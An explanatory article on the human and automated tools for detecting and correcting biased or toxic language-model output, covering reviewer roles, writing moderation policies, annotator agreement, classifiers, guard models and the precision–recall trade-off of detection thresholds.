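# Human oversight tools for detecting and correcting biased or toxic output from language models

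## What biased and toxic output is, and where people review it

Human oversight tools for language models are the software and procedures people use to find and correct unacceptable text from these models. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Organisations use these programs to answer customers, draft letters, summarise files and recommend decisions. Each piece of text a model produces is an output. A small share of outputs do harm by insulting someone, repeating a stereotype, or giving one group worse service than another.

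Toxic output insults, threatens, demeans or harasses a person or group. Biased output stereotypes a group, or treats people differently because of the group they belong to. Each organisation defines the exact limits in its policy, the written rules on which outputs are unacceptable. A reviewer is a person who judges an output against the policy and can approve, change or block it. Reviewers often use a detector, software that scores an output for policy violations. Some detectors are language models, known as guard models.

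### How a model comes to produce such text

Language models learn from enormous collections of internet text. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, trace toxic output largely to the hate speech, stereotypes and abuse that such collections inevitably contain. A model that has learned to predict this material can also produce it. The output also depends heavily on the prompt, the text that a user or another program feeds in. In the tests in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), more toxic prompts drew more toxic replies, and models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 responded to toxic prompts with toxic text at measured probabilities above 98%. Even non-toxic prompts can draw toxic text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety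 training, gave toxic continuations to 4.2% of them.

Toxic output also depends partly on chance, because the same prompt can produce different text on each run. Goethals and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each on two small open models. Most prompts never produced toxic text. One fragment about a "band of merry Trump-" produced it in 27 of 100 runs on one model and 3 of 100 on the other. At a rate of 3 in 100, someone who tries the prompt ten times has about a three in four chance of seeing no toxic text.

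Developers greatly reduce biased and toxic output in ordinary use through further training, often called alignment training, which rewards the model for replies that people prefer and for declining harmful requests. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results automatically. It forecast about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. This figure excludes the effect of the blocking systems around the model, and OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Rates can be much higher when testers deliberately provoke a model. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four small models that had already been through alignment training gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.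 The two results are compatible, because the first concerns everyday traffic to a leading model and the second a stress test of much weaker ones. An organisation cannot predict its own rate from either result.

Alignment training does not fully prevent toxic output, partly because it changes what a model tends to write more than what it is able to write. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The components that promote toxic words had barely changed, but many tiny shifts elsewhere were enough to steer the text away from those words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a later study of four models, found that a few "toxic neurons" cannot account for the whole reduction, so the details remain in dispute. *Large Language Models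 Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supports the general point, finding that alignment training reorganises and concentrates the ability to write harmful text, including hate speech, without erasing it.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead acts on the training data. It identifies the fragments of text that contribute most to toxicity and suppresses their influence during training. This cut toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models, but some harmful text will still reach the people who review the output.

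### Three kinds of harmful output

The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Toxicity and Bias Detection* distinguishes explicit toxicity, implicit bias and unfair differences in outputs across groups. Reviewers need different evidence to detect each one.

Explicit toxicity is offensive on its face. For example, a customer asks why a parcel is late, and the draft reply calls the customer too stupid to read a tracking page. Context still matters, since a reply that quotes the same insult to explain why a moderator removed a post may be acceptable.

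Text can express a stereotype without using an offensive word. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Indian caste system, in which Brahmins traditionally rank highest and Chamars near the bottom. When asked whether a Brahmin or a Chamar should lead a temple committee, a model declines to choose. But when given the sentence "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" and a list of castes, it fills the gap with "Brahmin". Across the seven models in the study, the refusal rate was 8.7% for prompts that linked a caste to something negative, such as being polluted, and only 1.0% for prompts that linked one to something flattering. A reviewer who looks for slurs will miss the flattering stereotypes.

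The study needs some care because its authors work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety tools, and their summary does not quite fit their results. They write that models counter stereotypes when the question is openly about bias. Yet on the task that tested bias most openly, choosing between groups for a position or a resource, the models refused only 16% of prompts and took the stereotypical option in 98% of the rest. The results still support the narrower finding that a model's measured bias depends heavily on how the tester asks.

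Other work also suggests that training reduces explicit bias more effectively than implicit bias. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found stereotypical associations in GPT-4, even though the model showed no bias on three standard tests. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), alignment training cut explicit racial bias in Llama 3 70B from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on a word-association task, the same training increased how often the model linked "black" to negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. When the prompts used racially distinctive names instead of colour words, however, the trained model's figure dropped to 38.5%. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that explicit bias fell during the training of two much smaller Llama models, while implicit bias stayed roughly level. It is therefore unclear whether alignment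 training makes implicit bias worse, but a good score on a test of explicit bias is weak evidence that implicit bias has gone away.

Unequal treatment is harder still to detect, because even a careful reviewer can't see it in a single output. OpenAI tests for it with conversations in which the user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." Suppose that Brian's hero sets off to fight the dragon and Ashley's heroine waits in a tower. Either story would pass review on its own, but the difference between them is biased. That bias becomes serious if it recurs over thousands of users, or if the request concerns a refund or a job application. OpenAI's test grew out of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which looked for such differences across real chatbot conversations and found that later training reduces them. A comparison that changes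 only a marker of group membership, such as the user's name, is called a paired test.

### Where a reviewer can stand

A person can review a model's output before anyone uses it, while someone is still writing it, in a later check, or when somebody complains.

Requiring approval before use gives reviewers the most options, because they can reword, replace or block the text before it goes out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), treats this as potentially the most consequential moment for oversight, because a person can step in before the output takes effect. Approval before use also causes delays and requires enough staff to read every output awaiting approval.

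An editor revises the model's draft, as when a customer-service agent adjusts a suggested reply before sending it. In principle, an editor can change as much as an approver can, and more easily, since rewriting is already the job. But the editor starts from the model's draft, and the EDPS warns, about automated decisions in general, that a system's suggestions frame the options a person considers. An editor may well fix a letter's grammar but leave its cool tone towards one kind of customer unchanged.

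Someone who checks a sample of outputs afterwards cannot protect the people who have already read them. The organisation can apologise or send a correction only to people whose cases were in the sample, and the EDPS points out that errors in the other cases may go unnoticed. The checker can still influence future outputs by changing the policy, the detector, the instructions to the model, or the choice of model. An advantage over approval is that the checker can compare many outputs side by side. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives group fairness as an example of something that overseers monitor across many decisions rather than in individual ones.

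Complaints reveal outputs that every earlier check missed. The person who handles them can correct the individual case and press for wider changes. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require developers to retrain a system. However, people complain only about what they notice, such as an insult, and a customer probably won't notice that her offer is slightly less generous than her neighbour's.

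Review at these positions can be combined, and it has to be when the problem is unequal treatment. An approver's correction fixes one text, while a change made after a later check can affect every text the model writes from then on.

### Seeing the problem and being able to act

A person in any of these positions provides oversight only if they can intervene as well as watch. Gaube and colleagues' definition requires people to monitor a system's operation and output and to intervene when necessary. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions an overseer must meet. The overseer needs causal power, meaning an available action that would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning knowledge that the harm is coming and of which action would avert it. The overseer also needs fitting intentions, meaning the wish to prevent the harm,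 and self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as not being, for instance, tired or drunk.

It is easy to mistake a reviewer's formal authority for causal power, the practical ability to change what a system does. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories that decided how much help they got. Advisers had the right to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory have stopped faulty notices, but management rewarded volume. Neither system was a language model, but people who review language model output could face similar limits. A reviewer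 who spots a stereotype but can only log it has no power to correct it. Even a reviewer who can block any reply will often lack the knowledge to judge it if they have only four seconds to read it. The law has also begun to require oversight, notably in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems.

### Counting what review catches

People commonly use a few measures to assess a detector or a reviewer. For example, if 20 of 1,000 outputs break the policy, the base rate (the share of all outputs that are violations) is 2%. A detector might flag 30 of the 1,000 outputs, of which 15 are real violations.

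- **Recall** is the share of real violations that the detector catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are real violations, here 15 of 30, or 50%.
- **Specificity** is the share of acceptable outputs that the detector correctly leaves alone. It wrongly flagged 15 of the 980 acceptable ones, so specificity is about 98.5%.

Half the flags are false alarms even though the detector is right about nearly every acceptable output. Violations are so rare that a small error rate among the many acceptable outputs produces as many flags as the violations do.

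Over-reliance means following a machine's judgement when the machine is wrong and the person would have done better alone. For example, a reviewer might pass a demeaning reply because the detector gave it a low score. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell markedly when the suggestions were wrong. Frequent agreement is not enough to establish over-reliance. Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but we can't tell whether they relied on it too much without knowing how often the recommendations were wrong.

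Later calculations use an invented case in which a company's assistant drafts 100,000 customer replies a day and 500 of them, or 0.5%, break the company's policy. The 500 include only replies that a careful reader could recognise as violations individually, and exclude unequal treatment that shows only across many replies. The assumed rate is close to the 0.6% that Goethals and colleagues measured for one of their small models on test prompts, some of them known to provoke toxic text. It is nearly 60 times OpenAI's forecast for harassment alone. A company with a leading model and ordinary customers might well have fewer violations.

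## Writing the rules reviewers apply

The invented company can count 500 violations a day only if its reviewers agree on what a violation is. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement was 74% in the group that went by personal opinion, 72.5% in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 94% in the group given detailed guidelines. People wrote these posts, but reviewers of model output also apply written rules, and a short definition probably helps them just as little.

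### Turning a sentence into a rule

Suppose the company's policy starts out with the sentence "Replies must not contain offensive stereotypes." Two conscientious reviewers can apply this quite differently, because they take offence at different things. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a small guard model that labels text under whatever policy its user supplies, and they object to a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" for the same reason. They prefer a clause that defines the forbidden act and lists the groups. Their policies contain a definition, a list of what counts as a violation, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples. With severity levels added, the company's rule might look like this:

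| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | A reply breaks this rule if it attributes a trait, ability or habit to people because they belong to a listed group (race, caste, religion, nationality, sex, sexual orientation, disability or age). |
| Included | Flattering generalisations. Guesses about a customer from her group, such as "As a woman, you'll prefer the simpler router." |
| Excepted | Quotation: the reply attributes the words to someone else and does not endorse them. Counterspeech: the reply repeats a stereotype in order to reject it. Reclaimed slurs: the reply keeps a slur that the customer used about herself in text she asked the assistant to edit. |
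| Borderline example | "At your age the app may be confusing, so I've posted you a paper form." This is a violation if the customer never mentioned trouble with the app. |
| Severity | Low: the reviewer rewrites the sentence. High: the reply demeans the group or changes what the customer is offered, so the reviewer blocks and reports it. |

The exceptions need the most care. Groups sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), members of three such groups judged posts twice, once imagining that the author belonged to the group and once that the author did not. For two of the three slurs, they tended to want fewer posts reported when they imagined an insider. A language model belongs to no such group, so the company's exception covers only what the customer says about herself, which a reviewer can check by reading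 the conversation. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoid criteria that require a reader to guess an author's intentions or establish whether a claim is true.

An exemption in *Case as Judge* (2026) fails that test. Content-safety experts wrote it for a moderation benchmark, to lower the risk level of posts that describe one individual factually without generalising about a gender. The distinction between a person and a group is useful here too, but a reviewer often can't tell from the text whether the description is factual. The company could instead exempt statements about a customer that are based on something she wrote.

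Reviewers who agree that a text is bad may still disagree about how bad it is. HateXplain is a collection of posts that annotators sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement in it was between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with the third expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. Such disagreement is one reason to tie severity levels to something a reviewer can observe, such as a worse offer.

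### The trial round

Before the rule takes effect, two or more reviewers independently label the same texts, and the policy's author reads every text they disagree on. A random sample of 1,000 of the company's replies would contain only about five violations, so the author has to add replies that a detector flagged or that drew complaints.

Chakrabarti and colleagues located weak wording with less human reading. They had a language model rephrase a policy while keeping its meaning, and an automated labeller then applied both wordings to the same texts. People read only the texts whose two labels differed, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the labels matched with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9. This exposes rules whose effect depends on phrasing. But if neither wording mentions quotation, the labeller may treat quotations identically under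 both, and nobody will look at them, so the company would still need a trial with people.

The right remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish mistakes about the task, ambiguous wording, and real differences in values. They inferred the implicit rules that individual annotators followed when rating chatbot replies. Some annotators had marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, a mistake that clearer instructions can fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the policy did not make clear whether that was enough. *ToxiREX* (2026) adds that some disagreements need no remedy, because both answers are right or because the disagreement follows from an earlier one.

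The same thing could happen with the stereotype rule. A customer writes that the courier must have stolen her parcel because "those people always do", and the draft reply says only that the company will trace it. One reviewer flags the reply because of the customer's words, and another because the assistant did not challenge them. The author therefore adds: "Judge only the reply. A reply may leave a customer's stereotype unanswered, but may not agree with it." The second sentence also settles whether silence is acceptable, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that clearing up an ambiguity often means making such a choice. The reviewer who objected to the silence may follow the new rule and still think it wrong.

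When reviewers record which part of the rule they relied on, it is easier to see where they disagree, even if that doesn't settle the dispute. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two models that applied the policy of Bluesky, a social network. When they disagreed over whether a post was rude, one model more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Human annotators agreed in 60% of these cases on which model had better support in the policy, but they agreed in only 40% on which had made the better decision.

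### Agreement beyond chance

The trial also needs a measure of agreement, and the simple percentage of texts on which reviewers agree is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 50 of 1,000 texts, with 25 flagged by both.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 25 | 25 |
| First reviewer passes | 25 | 925 |

They agree on 950 texts, or 95%. But two people who each flagged 5% of texts at random would agree nearly as often. Both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of texts and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, which makes 90.5% agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually fill:

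κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The 0.47 is a fairer description of these two reviewers, because when one flags a text, the other flags it only half the time. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement in larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing answers. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.15 for the short definition and 0.78 for the detailed guidelines.

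Kappa depends heavily on the base rate. If the two reviewers had each flagged 500 of the 1,000 texts and still agreed on 95%, kappa would be 0.90. Kappa measured on a trial sample with many violations is therefore a poor guide to agreement on ordinary traffic. A high kappa also doesn't show that a rule is good, since reviewers can apply a bad rule consistently.

### What reviewers bring with them

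Reviewers' judgements of toxicity vary with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questionnaires about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. The correlation was −0.44 for conservative politics and −0.47 for the view that offensive speech should be free of restriction. Ratings varied less with race, as Black participants rated the same posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings. More conservative raters were also more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Both studies asked for opinions and supplied no definition, so they show people's own views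 more than how they would apply a detailed policy. Röttger and colleagues expect guidelines to reduce such effects without removing them, because no guidelines cover every case.

Ratings of model output also differ between groups. The main evidence comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a collection of rated conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. For one part, 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 after removing careless work. Oesterling and colleagues found in these ratings that college-educated annotators judged a reply suggesting tea for a cough unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less judged it safe. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) identified ethnicity and gender as consistent sources of polarised judgements across several collections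 of toxicity and hate-speech labels.

Reviewers' first language and labelling experience may also affect their judgements, though the evidence is thin. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had 57 employees of one multinational company compare harmful replies with versions that a second model had rewritten. When judging fairness, participants chose the rewrite 88% of the time, but those whose first language was not English were 85% less likely to do so. The 85% must refer to odds, because a drop that large in probability would not fit the overall 88%. Labelling experience affected choices about relevance, but only six participants had any. Across all the criteria together, none of the three factors tested (language, location and experience) had a significant effect.

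*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, warns that group membership is a poor guide to any one person's judgement. In a study by Chance and colleagues, 21 annotators each judged 100 posts containing a slur that targets a group they belong to. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha never above 0.33 on any question. When the annotators had to say whether a slur appeared in a quotation, in counterspeech or in some other context, alpha ranged from −0.03 to 0.22 depending on the slur. The study had only six to nine annotators per slur, gave them no training and showed them posts without the surrounding context. Even so, its results are a reason for caution about the stereotype rule, whose exceptions depend on these same categories. Reviewers applying the rule therefore check whether the reply itself attributes the words to someone else or rejects them, instead of relying on their own sense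 of the context.

### Settling a disagreement

Most projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which takes little effort and cancels out occasional carelessness. But with small panels, the result depends on who is working. If 40% of all reviewers would flag a certain reply, a random panel of three will flag it about 35% of the time. A vote can also override the people a rule is meant to protect. In the DICES ratings, Oesterling and colleagues found that within most of the demographic groups they examined, a majority considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had passed. These replies were not all the same for each group.

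An expert can rule instead, and can give reasons that later go into the policy as examples. Aroyo and colleagues report that safety experts and the majority of ordinary raters reached different verdicts on 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the experts considered 30% of the conversations unsafe, and only the majority of raters considered another 4% unsafe. The experts write guidelines for raters, so they probably applied the company's standards more faithfully. That doesn't make them better judges of what hurts a customer, and the 4% could include harms they didn't recognise.

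Another option is to give more weight to the people whom a text targets. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents software for this that learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new text. A moderator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example half women, and the software repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. Juries composed by moderators of online communities produced different verdicts from a conventional classifier on 14% of comments. The software also predicted individual ratings more accurately. For Black annotators, the average error on a five-point scale fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

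Jury learning requires someone to choose openly whose judgement counts, whereas under a majority vote this depends on who happened to do the labelling. However, the jurors are simulated, and *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual annotators do worse on people who disagree more with everyone else. The measured effect was small, but it matters because a jury exists largely to represent such people. A company could instead convene real people from the affected groups, at greater cost, though the results of Chance and colleagues suggest that they would disagree among themselves.

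Finally, the company can record how reviewers split, for example that four of ten flagged a reply. This preserves the minority view and marks the reply as contested, but someone must still decide how many objections are enough to block it. Röttger and colleagues add that a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text, and that it mixes sincere differences with mistakes. Training a detector on the full spread may not help much. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, models lost about 22 percentage points of accuracy on disputed posts whether they learned from majority labels or from the full spread.

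For daily work, the strongest case is for letting an expert decide, because customers need consistent decisions and the expert's written reasons can help improve the rule. It is better for the company to settle disputes over values when it revises the policy, with a wide range of people taking part, including those the rule protects.

### Why disagreement limits measured accuracy

People assign the reference labels used to measure a detector. With the two reviewers whose kappa was 0.47, a detector that reproduced the first reviewer's decisions perfectly would score 50% recall and 50% precision against the second reviewer's labels. You can't tell from the scores alone whether the detector or the labels are wrong. The same problem arises when the company tests a new reviewer against a colleague's decisions.

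Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a common measure, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one. The score fell to 0.73 when the calculation accounted for annotators outside the majority. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes the approach, which compares a classifier's output with each annotator's own stable opinion rather than the majority label.

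Trained raters may miss violations too. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes how two researchers relabelled 500 user comments that Google's policy raters had already judged, with a third helping to settle disagreements. The researchers concluded that 8% of the comments the raters had passed might be violations. If they were right, even a faultless detector could not score above about 92% precision on the study's test data, half of which were violations. But the researchers may well have been wrong, since they lacked the raters' training and could not see the surrounding conversation.

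Labelling errors distort measured accuracy more when violations are rare. Suppose the invented company's reference labels include all 500 real violations among 100,000 replies but also wrongly mark 1% of the 99,500 acceptable ones. The labels then show 1,495 violations. A perfect detector would flag only the 500 real ones, so its measured recall would be 33%. The company can correct many of these errors by having the policy's author reread the 1,495 marked replies, which is far less work than relabelling all 100,000. Where reviewers disagree over values, rereading won't produce a label they all accept, and the company can measure accuracy only against its chosen interpretation.

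## Scoring each output automatically

Nobody at the invented company can read 100,000 replies a day, so a detector scores every reply and flags the suspicious ones. Older detectors are classifiers that turn a text into a number. Newer ones are guard models, which take a policy and a conversation as input and generate a written verdict.

### How a classifier produces a score

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, describe a small classifier for Polish text. It splits a text into fragments and converts them into numbers. A neural network called an encoder combines these into a list of 768 numbers that represents the whole text. For each of five categories, including hate and vulgarity, the classifier multiplies the 768 numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a total, z. A standard formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

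score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The classifier flags the text if any score reaches the threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Because it scores each category separately, it can flag one text as both hateful and vulgar.

The weights come from labelled examples. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, and the classifier learned to predict the share of raters who applied each label. If 66% of raters called a text hateful, the target score was 0.66.

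Classifiers like this are fast. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) report in *Opir* that their classifiers typically take under 30 milliseconds to process a text of 1,024 fragments, and that their smallest model takes under 10. The classifiers also read a list of category names along with the text, so a user can add a category without retraining. But a classifier may do badly on text unlike its training examples. Stepanov and Smechov cite research in which classifiers trained on social media were much less accurate on real chatbot conversations.

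### The rise and closure of Perspective API

The best-known classifier is Perspective API, an online service that Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score comments for toxicity. It was free, covered 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and researchers soon applied it to language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data.

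Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its labelling instructions accepted either condition alone. A rude joke that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

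Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language change, but users could not tell when the model had changed. Pozzobon and colleagues showed the effect in 2023 by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark also changed. A company that relied on such a service could have reported a sharp fall in toxic replies even though its assistant had not changed. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of old replies would reveal such changes.

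Perspective scored each text without its context and used only the first 501 characters. A detector that isn't given the customer's request can't apply the company's exception for reclaimed slurs.

The score was also easy to misread. A score of 0.8 did not mean that 80% of such comments were toxic or that 80% of people would call them toxic. Jigsaw had normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, unlike any ordinary stream of comments. Researchers nevertheless used cut-offs such as 0.7 to turn scores into labels, often without reporting the cut-off.

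Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as AI has advanced, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it. They warn that some replacements share its weaknesses. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, is also free, and OpenAI may change the model behind it without changing the name. A company that downloads a detector and runs its own copy can at least decide when to change it.

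### How a guard model reaches a verdict

The company's software gives a guard model a single input containing the policy, the conversation and an instruction to judge the assistant's last reply. Like any language model, the guard model responds by predicting the next piece of text, but it has been trained to begin with a verdict such as "unsafe". It may then name the category of violation.

*Llama Guard* (2023) introduced this approach with a version of Meta's Llama 2 model. The list of forbidden categories is part of the input, so users can change it. Google's guard models, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), check for sexually explicit text, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech, but a polite stereotype may fit none of these categories. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) fits the company's stereotype rule better, because it checks both prompts and replies for social bias as a separate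 risk and lets users define other risks.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard rates text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses "controversial" for replies that are not explicitly harmful but could be risky or offensive in some contexts or to some audiences. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), one version of Qwen3Guard judges a finished text, and another judges the text so far after each new fragment. The second version could stop a reply partway through.

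OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a full written policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested it with the policy in the part of the input for the developer's instructions and the conversation in the part for the user's messages. A sample policy in *CourtGuard* (2026) lists violating content, such as medical advice without a disclaimer, under the label 1 and allowed content, such as general educational information, under the label 0. The company could convert its stereotype rule to this format by listing flattering generalisations under 1 and quotation and counterspeech under 0.

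Some guard models also give reasons. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) has an optional mode in which it writes a short argument applying the policy and citing the violated categories before it gives its verdict. Such reasoning takes computing time. In one 2026 comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest setting, compared with 12 for Qwen3Guard.

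A guard model's written verdict has no threshold to adjust, but software can calculate a score from the probabilities the model gives each possible verdict. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Some guard models supply scores directly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* asked a model called Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one for each harm in the policy. The paper treated a post as safe if every score was below 0.5, and otherwise labeled it with the highest-scoring harm.

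A guard model's verdicts can depend on how a policy is phrased, so *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) recommends testing how much the verdicts change when the policy is reworded. Hartmann and colleagues add that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. The company should therefore store the policy text and the exact model version with every score.

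### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose the company's detector has 90% recall and 98% specificity. On a normal day, with 500 violations among 100,000 replies, it produces:

- violations caught: 0.90 × 500 = 450
- false alarms: 0.02 × 99,500 = 1,990
- precision: 450 / (450 + 1,990) ≈ 18%

More than four in five flagged replies are acceptable, and 50 violations go unflagged. On a test set with 500 violations and 500 acceptable replies, the same detector would again catch 450 violations but raise only 10 false alarms, for a precision of 98%. Its F1 score would be 0.94 on the test set and 0.31 on the company's traffic. A published F1 score is therefore a poor guide to precision on real traffic unless violations are about as common there as in the test set.

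Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed violations, and vice versa. The figures below are invented, but the pattern applies to any detector that returns a range of scores.

| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 95% | 480 | 20 | 4,975 | 9% |
| Middle | 90% | 98% | 450 | 50 | 1,990 | 18% |
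| High | 70% | 99.6% | 350 | 150 | 398 | 47% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one catches 30 more violations and adds 2,985 false alarms, or about 100 for each extra violation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation does and how many flags reviewers can read.

Real detectors show the same trade-off. Two versions of Bielik Guard differ only in a corrected threshold for crime. The correction raised precision on real user prompts from 67% to 78%, but cut recall from 70% to 56% on a separate set of mostly crime-related prompts. With Qwen3Guard, the user's main choice is whether to flag "controversial" text as well as "unsafe" text. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both settings on chatbot replies. Flagging only "unsafe" replies wrongly flagged 1.7% of the safe ones and caught about 50% of the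 harmful ones, as estimated from the paper's F1 scores and false-alarm rates. Flagging "controversial" replies as well raised those figures to 6.4% and about 71%.

Detectors can have low precision on ordinary traffic. Wróbel and colleagues ran several detectors at their default settings on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, and people checked the flagged texts against each detector's own policy. Precision was 13.6% for a version of Llama Guard 3 and 11.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, compared with 77.7% for Bielik Guard. The researchers built Bielik Guard, and its figure is based on only about 85 flags. Nobody read the texts that every detector had passed, so we don't know how many violations each one missed. The test also covered only user prompts, not model replies.

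### Comparing guard models in 2026

Ovalle and colleagues work at Reflection, the company that makes Iris Content Guard. This detector combines features of both generations because it is built from a language model but returns 14 category scores instead of text. It learned its policy in training, so the user does not supply one. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe replies, and then at most 10%.

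| Model | Safe replies flagged at default setting | Harmful replies caught at 5% limit | Harmful replies caught at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 5.8% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, flagging "controversial" too | 6.4% | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 4.5% | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 10.1% | 35.4% | 67.4% |

The performance of gpt-oss-safeguard collapses at the 5% limit because of how its scores are spread. Models that reason before they answer tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. Many real violations and false alarms then have almost the same score, so a stricter threshold discards both. A company that wants to tune its detector closely should check how a reasoning model's scores are spread before choosing it.

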